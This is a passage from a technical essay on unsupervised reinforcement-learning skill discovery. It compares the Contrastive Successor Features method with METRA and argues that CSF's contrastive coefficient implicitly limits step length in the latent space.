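If this analysis is right, a method that trains φ on the contrastive bound and rewards the policy for alignment alone should work as well as METRA. Zheng and colleagues built such a method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). Each round of training collects new experience and then makes three updates:

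1. It adjusts φ to raise the contrastive bound, with the second term multiplied by a coefficient ξ = 5.
2. It trains a network ψ(s,a,z) to predict the discounted sum of future changes in φ. These predictions are the successor features.
3. It adjusts the policy to choose actions for which ψ(s,a,z)·z is large.

CSF has no explicit metric and no adjustable constraint. Zheng and colleagues compared it with METRA and four other methods. They ran each method ten times in METRA's five environments and in Robobin, where a robot arm reaches for and pushes objects. They measured coverage and the fraction of time the robot stayed at a requested goal. They also trained controllers to solve five later tasks.

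| Test | CSF ahead | About equal | METRA ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Robobin | Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Kitchen | Quadruped |
| Staying at a goal | Ant | HalfCheetah, Robobin | Quadruped, Humanoid, Kitchen (all slightly) |
| Later tasks | Ant reaching several goals | HalfCheetah hurdles | Quadruped goal; HalfCheetah and Humanoid goals (slightly) |

CSF is roughly as good as METRA overall, and it beat DIAYN and the other mutual information methods on all the later tasks. Both methods are sensitive to the number of label dimensions, CSF more than METRA, and the comparison used different numbers of dimensions in different environments. Neither method worked consistently in a game where the agent has to find its way between five rooms whose layout changes.

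Three further experiments on Ant show what CSF depends on. When Zheng and colleagues put the anti-exploration term back into the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills. Performance collapsed when they changed how the method scores a transition against a label, for example by replacing φ(s′) − φ(s) with a single network that takes both states as input. Setting ξ to 2, 5 or 10 increased coverage, while setting it to 1 or less reduced it.

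### Whether CSF does without distance

The first of these experiments is evidence against the broader claim that maximising mutual information is enough. When the policy was given the full bound instead of part of it, with nothing else changed, the skills disappeared. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that simply maximising mutual information may not produce diverse skills. They do show that a method can match METRA with a φ trained on a mutual information bound and no stated metric.

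The objective may still contain an implicit distance. The score uses φ(s′) − φ(s), so the undiscounted reward over an episode depends only on how far φ has moved from its starting value. The variant with a single network that takes both states as input lacks this property. It could reward a leg for twitching one way and again for twitching back, which may be why it failed. Zheng and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that rewarding changes of state encourages coverage.

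The coefficient ξ may supply the other half of a metric, a limit on the length of each step. Consider a transition that identifies its two-dimensional label with certainty. Its contribution to φ's training objective is

L − ξ log I₀(L)

where L is the length of Δφ and I₀(L), a Bessel function, is the average of exp(L cos θ) over all directions θ. With ξ = 1, this keeps growing with L, so φ gains by stretching the transition without limit. With ξ = 2 it peaks at L = 1.16, and with ξ = 5 at L = 0.41. If φ could set the length of each transition separately, no step would be longer than 0.41 at ξ = 5, and two states k steps apart could be at most 0.41k apart in the latent space. That is METRA's temporal constraint on a different scale.

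Zheng and colleagues instead compare ξ to the coefficient that sets the trade-off in an information bottleneck. But the step-length interpretation fits their finding that coverage improves when ξ is above 1. This is only suggestive, because φ is a single function of the state and can't really set each length independently. Measuring the step lengths in trained CSF models would test the interpretation.

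Even the looser constraint in the paper's first proposition favours long journeys. Suppose the squared length of Δφ has to average 1 over a 200-step episode. A steady walk can change φ by 1 at every step, for a total of 200. A pose that takes 5 steps to reach can change φ only during those steps. Each change can then have a squared length of 40, or a length of about 6.3, for a total of about 32. With METRA's limit on every step, the total for the pose would be only 5, so averaging weakens the preference for travel but doesn't remove it.

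The challenge therefore changes the explanation of static skills less than it seems to. Zheng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem that mutual information ignores distance, and it still holds. They show that removing the saturating term from the policy's reward is essential, which agrees with the LSD ablation, but they don't show that removing it is enough without a limit on how far φ can stretch each step. In LSD, dropping that limit while keeping the plain dot product drastically reduced coverage. CSF's contrastive loss appears to provide such a limit, whether or not it is called a metric.

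The experiments also don't show that distance is the only thing DIAYN lacks. The anti-exploration term discourages movement that the policy hasn't yet learned to match to its labels. This resembles the novelty problem, in which unfamiliar states earn little reward because the discriminator hasn't trained on them. LSD, METRA and CSF all reward movement along a label's direction even where no discriminator has been trained to recognise the skill, as long as φ extrapolates sensibly. Some of their advantage may come from this.

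### Movement from other sources

Work from 2025 and 2026 puts less weight on the choice between mutual information and Wasserstein distance. Rho and colleagues (2026) group the two together because both reward skills for being distinct, and on a complex robot both can produce skills that are easy to tell apart but hard to interpret or reuse. On this view, adding a distance makes skills move farther but doesn't necessarily make them meaningful.

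In the sumo experiment, the discriminator's only input was the state of the robot's own body, the kind of input that allowed DIAYN to learn poses instead of movement. The objective also contained no explicit metric. People could still use the skills to steer Ant through a maze.

They argue that the game shapes the behaviours and mutual information mainly labels them. If so, mutual information can organise a set of behaviours, but something else has to produce them. LSD, METRA and CSF also fit this description, since each labels movement that a separate part of the objective encourages.

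The sumo game's rules reward pushing an opponent across the ground, so the game doesn't show that distance is unnecessary. Like the x-y prior, the rules come from a person, but they leave the robot free to find its own way of winning.

Language-Guided Skill Discovery (Rho and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's descriptions of states to encourage skills that differ in meaning. Reference Grounded Skill Discovery uses recorded motions, which largely determine the skills it can learn. Rho and colleagues object that describing every state becomes impractical as robots gain more joints, and that a varied set of recorded motions can be expensive to prepare. Game rules take only a few lines of code, but someone still has to think of a game in which useful movements win.
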